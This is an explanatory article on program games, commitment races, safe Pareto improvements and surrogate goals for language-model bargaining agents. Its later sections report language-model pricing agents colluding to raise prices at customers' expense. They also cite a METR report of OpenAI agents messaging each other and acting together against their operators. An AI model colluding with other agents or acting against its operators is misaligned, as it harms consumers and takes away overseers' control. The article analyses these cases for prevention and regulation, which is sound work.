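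The researchers tested the method on four games. In the three simplest, both players always receive the same payoff, so neither has a reason to exploit the other. This is the most difficult of those three, the Climbing Game:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

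The best outcome is for both to play A, but this is risky for a player who doesn't know what the other will do. If Player 1 considers all three of Player 2's actions equally likely, it expects a payoff of about −6.3 from A, −7.7 from B and 3.7 from C, so it should play C. If Player 1 can read Player 2's program and see that it plays A, it can safely play A too.

The agents reached the best outcome in this game almost immediately, as they did in the other two simple games. Reading the opponent's program doesn't fully explain this. Suppose Player 2's program plays C. Player 1's best reply is C, Player 2's best reply to that is B, and Player 1's best reply to B is B. Both then get 7 and stay at B, because either would get −30 by switching to A alone. To reach 11, at least one agent must have played A from the beginning or chosen it for some reason other than the opponent's program. Presumably,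 the model inferred from the payoffs that A was best for both.

Results were less stable in the fourth game, in which two agents could collect food only together and split the reward in proportion to their skill levels. Some pairs of programs came close to the best known score, but average performance varied widely and fell in the later stages. Some programs failed to run. The method kept the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff. This suits agents that share a goal, but two rivals wouldn't decide when to stop this way.

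None of these games was a Prisoner's Dilemma. The method would probably fail in the one-round version because the finished programs don't read each other. If Player 2's program can't respond to Player 1's code, Player 1's best reply is to defect, and the same is true for Player 2 on its turn. To cooperate, the model would have to write a program that reads the opponent's program while it runs.

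## When does disclosure make outcomes worse?

Disclosure can do direct harm by exposing something that had to stay secret, as simulation did with the password in the business game. It can also lead to harm when no secret gets out, because agents that can bind themselves to rules may commit to incompatible demands, and agents that cooperate may do so at other people's expense.

### Demands that don't fit together

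Programs that read each other can enforce unequal splits in the Prisoner's Dilemma, such as 2.5 for one player and 0.5 for the other. Suppose each player submits a program that accepts only the split that gives its own player 2.5, and otherwise defects. Each program correctly reads that the other accepts only the opposite split, so both defect and both players earn 0.

To see why anyone would submit such a program, suppose the alternative is a flexible program, which accepts the other's demand if there is one and otherwise cooperates. These are the average payoffs:

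| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 demands 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **Player 1 demands 2.5** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The choice between programs is now a game of Chicken. If Player 1 thinks Player 2 will be flexible with probability *y*, demanding is worth 2.5*y* and being flexible is worth 2*y* + 0.5(1 − *y*). Demanding is better when *y* is above one half, so if both players think the other will probably be flexible, both demand and get 0. Reading the other program doesn't help, because by then both players have submitted theirs.

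*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to Owner 1 and 1 to Owner 2, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, the owners don't meet and both get 0. If each owner expects the other's assistant to back down when it reads a program that always insists on its owner's preferred slot, both owners send such a program and the meeting never happens.

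These outcomes aren't Nash equilibria, since either player would have done better by giving way. Each player guessed wrong about what the other would submit.

A clash can cost the players much more when a demand comes with a threat, such as going to war.

### The race to commit first

Suppose Player 1 can publish a binding demand for 2.5 before Player 2 submits anything. Player 2 then gets 0.5 by being flexible and 0 by making its own demand, so it chooses to be flexible. The player who commits first gets 2.5 and the other gets 0.5, so each wants to be first.

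In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem a commitment race. A player who stops to think gives others time to commit first, so players may bind themselves before working out what the others want or whether another deal would be better for everyone. If news travels slowly, two players may each commit before hearing about the other's commitment. Smarter agents may not avoid this, because understanding the advantage of going first gives them more reason to hurry.

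The argument is weaker if players can commit to conditional rules. A player in a hurry could commit to "demand 2.5, unless the other player committed first". That rule keeps the advantage of speed and avoids the clash in a simple game like this one, but in a complicated situation players may not know in advance which commitments others could make or which commitments would conflict.

*Boomerang*, a proposal published online, tries to solve this with a delay. Players make commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain, that records when each commitment arrives. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed time, and the player who made it can withdraw it before then. The final decision to keep or withdraw it stays sealed until the deadline. A player who committed later can make this decision depend on the earlier player's decision, but not the other way round.

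In the proposal's example, two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −20 and the other gets 10. Alice commits to driving straight, and a second later Bob does the same because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. If both commitments were final, they would crash. With a one-minute delay, Bob can decide to withdraw his if Alice keeps hers. She keeps hers and he withdraws his, so she gets 10 and he gets −20.

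The delay also gives Alice and Bob time to find a better outcome. Under an additional rule, Bob can offer to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1, provided she stops too. Alice then gets 11 and Bob gets −1.

In the discussion below the proposal, one reader objects that Alice would prefer a commitment she couldn't withdraw, and would make it elsewhere. The reply is that Alice loses nothing by using the system, because her commitment becomes final before Bob's. But this holds only if Bob can't make a faster commitment outside the system, and getting everyone to use one system is probably the hardest part, according to the proposal. Players could also get around the secrecy rule by announcing a decision and paying a trusted third party to submit it. By design, one race remains at the very start, so the faster player still gets the better deal.

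### Improving every outcome at once

Another approach makes the players' disagreement less harmful without trying to resolve it. A safe Pareto improvement changes how a game is played so that every player ends up at least as well off as under their default play, however that play would have turned out. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries that both want a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by making an announcement or by sending its navy. If both make announcements, they share control and each gets a payoff of 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10.

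Suppose each country expects the other to back down, and so expects a payoff of about 5. No agreement can give both that much, because their payoffs can total at most 7. They might agree to replace war with joint control, worth 2 each. But without the risk of war, each country would do better by sending its navy whatever the other did, so both would send theirs and get 2 instead of the 5 they expected.

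The solution is to change all the payoffs in a way that preserves the incentives. Each country secretly writes down "announce" or "navy", and they reveal their choices together. They have promised to act on the result as follows:

| What the countries wrote | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only Country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
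| Only Country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 2 plus 0.6 times the old one. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last outcome, but this formula gives −4.)

The extra value comes from an option that the countries wouldn't use by default. Each could claim the whole seaway, including the other's established waters, but doing so alone would provoke international outrage and give that country −10. If both claim all of it and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, for the full total of 7. The countries get 5 and 2 on average by using a lottery that gives Country 1 the 8 two thirds of the time and Country 2 the 8 otherwise. They get −4 each on average by tossing a coin to decide whether to share control or fight.

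By default, Country 1 should send its navy if it thinks the chance that Country 2 will do so is below 3/13, or about 23%. The threshold for writing "navy" under the agreement is the same, so a country that would have sent its navy should write "navy". Whichever outcome the countries would have reached by default, each does at least as well under the agreement, and they don't have to agree on who would have backed down.

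This reasoning assumes that players ignore any action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is quite strong for real governments. A government might be more willing to risk a −4 than a −10, even if the other payoffs had changed to match.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, players delegated the game to representatives with altered goals. Others had to inspect how a representative worked to know that it had those goals. The countries' promises are easier to enforce, because anyone who watches what the countries do can tell whether they kept them. A court or a concern for reputation may be enough to make the countries keep their promises.

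Sauerberg and Oesterheld study three kinds of promise with this property:

- **Giving up actions.** Players promise not to use certain options. Finding out whether any such promise would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast for every game.
- **Playing a substitute game.** This is what the countries do. If players can use lotteries, a computer can quickly determine whether a suitable substitute exists. With two players, none exists if the default game has two or more different payoff pairs that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other.
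- **Acting on a revealed default.** Players prove what they would have done, then do something better. If everyone can prove this, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever any possible default outcome leaves room for one. It is a demanding condition, though it might hold for someone who had openly planned to copy a public figure's choice.

A follow-up paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), tested how often such improvements exist in 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and between three and nine actions per player. Substitute games produced an improvement in 9% of the games, and in 46% when the players could also promise to pay each other. However, 71% of the improvements with payments made only one player strictly better off. Random games may also differ a good deal from real disputes.

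Even payments don't help in the game where players can demand 2.5. When both players are flexible, they already share the maximum total of 4, so each player's payoff of 2 can't change. A formula that kept 2 fixed and raised the payoffs below it would lower the payoff of 2.5.

The 2026 paper suggests bringing in an outside investor. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars. The players always cooperate, which produces $4, but divide the money so that each gets the payoff listed in the table. The investor pays in advance for the right to whatever is left over, which is $0 if both players are flexible, $1 if one makes a demand and $4 if both do. If each player makes a demand half the time, the investor expects to receive $1.50. If the investor pays that amount and the players split it, each gets $0.75 whatever happens, which raises their average from $1.25 to $2. The investor must have no way to influence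 the players, because it profits when both make demands.

### Deflecting a threat

Threats allow a one-sided version of the same idea. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob could give his AI agent a surrogate goal, an instruction to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob suffers no harm.

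In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build such agents from language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat and a matching threat to burn money, and checked whether an agent responded to both the same way. Simply explaining the goal in a prompt worked much worse than the other methods.

The best overall method used three prompts. The model first checked whether the message contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote it as the harmful threat, and then responded to the rewritten version. The last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals. If it had, the model might have treated the threat as harmless and refused more often. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched responses to the harmful threat about equally well but had more side effects. Those tests used GPT-3.5, now a very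 old model.

A surrogate goal is only useful if Alice believes Bob's agent has it, so Bob needs a way to prove what his agent will do. Alice also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat to the harmful one if both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful threat, though this could backfire if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal.

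### Agreeing on which improvement to make

Most games that have one safe Pareto improvement have several, and the players may prefer different ones. Researchers disagree about how much of the original problem this brings back.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their default rules. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes it would accept, and they choose one that is on both lists. In the meeting example, two assistants that each insist on their own slot could switch to the third slot, so each owner gets 1 instead of 0.

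They prove that, under certain assumptions, players are always willing to accept outcomes that guarantee each of them at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is 1 in the meeting example. Accepting this guarantee doesn't weaken an owner's position, because the other owner gets at least 1 from any efficient deal. The main assumption is that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate. A player who expected such willingness to look like weakness might refuse.

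The guarantee can also be worthless. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one efficient outcome is for Player 1 to cooperate while Player 2 defects, which gives Player 1 a payoff of −1. Player 1 can get 0 by defecting, so a guarantee of −1 is no use. Even where the guarantee has some value, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may fail to agree on anything better.

Payments make it harder for players to agree on an improvement. In the 2026 experiments, payments created many more improvements but also more ways to divide the gains, so the players were less likely to favour the same improvement. If they fail to agree, they get their default outcome, which may still be war.

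### Cooperation that customers pay for

A safe Pareto improvement guarantees only that the players will be no worse off. If two sellers are in a price war, an agreement that raises both their profits may qualify even though it does so at their customers' expense. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) makes the general point that agents can coordinate to raise their owners' profits while leaving consumers worse off.

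Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $6 a unit. A hundred customers each buy one unit from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop can charge $9 or $10. If both charge $10, each earns $200, and if both charge $9, each earns $150. If only one charges $9, it earns $300 and the other earns nothing. Each shop earns more by charging $9 whatever the other does, so competition keeps the price down.

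Now suppose each shop submits a pricing program that charges $10 if the other shop's program is identical and $9 otherwise. A shop that switched to any other program would earn at most $150 instead of $200, so both charge $10. Together the shops gain $100, and their customers pay $100 more. In game theory, this is the same success as two CliqueBots cooperating.

Salcedo (2015), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, modeled firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a while, can discover how competitors' algorithms work, and can revise their own in response. Under certain conditions, total profits in every equilibrium are close to what a monopolist would earn.

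Both shops charging $9 remains an equilibrium if their programs are fixed forever. But if the shops can revise their programs, one can switch to a program that still charges $9 against its current rival but would charge $10 against a rival that also charged $10. Switching costs it nothing, and once the other shop has read the new program, it can earn more by charging $10 too.

The model's assumptions don't fit every market. A firm may be able to keep its algorithm secret, and a firm that can revise its algorithm instantly isn't committed to it. But secrecy may not protect customers for long, because firms that want to collude have a reason to make their algorithms readable.

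### Collusion without reading code

Pricing algorithms can also keep prices high by reacting to each other's past prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms couldn't communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts with a temporary price war.

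Language models have produced similar results. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested GPT-4 agents that set prices in a repeated market. The agents were told to earn long-run profits but were not told to collude, and they still set prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of the prompt substantially changed those prices.

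Communication can make outcomes worse. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as sellers in a simulated market colluded more when they could message each other. How readily they colluded also depended on the model and on pressure from authority figures in the scenario. These results aren't evidence about programs that read each other's code, because the messages were closer to cheap talk and the sellers had repeated chances to respond to one another.

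The difference matters for prevention. If the two shops rely on permanent retaliation instead of reading code, the high price is an equilibrium only when

200/(1 − *d*) ≥ 300 + 150*d*/(1 − *d*)

which means that the discount factor *d* must be at least 2/3. Shops that read each other's programs can sustain the high price in a single round. Hiding the code would stop the second method but not the first. On the other hand, a program that raises its price when it recognises a rival's code contains a rule that an investigator could find, while a neural network that has learned to punish price cuts may contain nothing so easy to read.

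Agents can also cooperate against the people who run them. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that many OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and acted together against their operators' intentions the month before. The incident is an example of coordination but not of a program equilibrium.

Cutting off communication may not prevent such behaviour. Heydari points out that users may keep other channels even when an organisation controls its official interface, and that habits formed through communication can persist after it stops. In the shops' case, it may work better to show pricing programs to a regulator but not to competitors. The regulator could then look for rules that respond to a rival's code, and the shops could not base their prices on each other's code.

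Regulators might also change the game itself. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone with a stake in the outcome who can choose which of two games others will play, without knowing which equilibrium the players will reach. It extends safe Pareto improvements to other ways of ranking outcomes, so a regulator could use a ranking that counts customers as well as shops.
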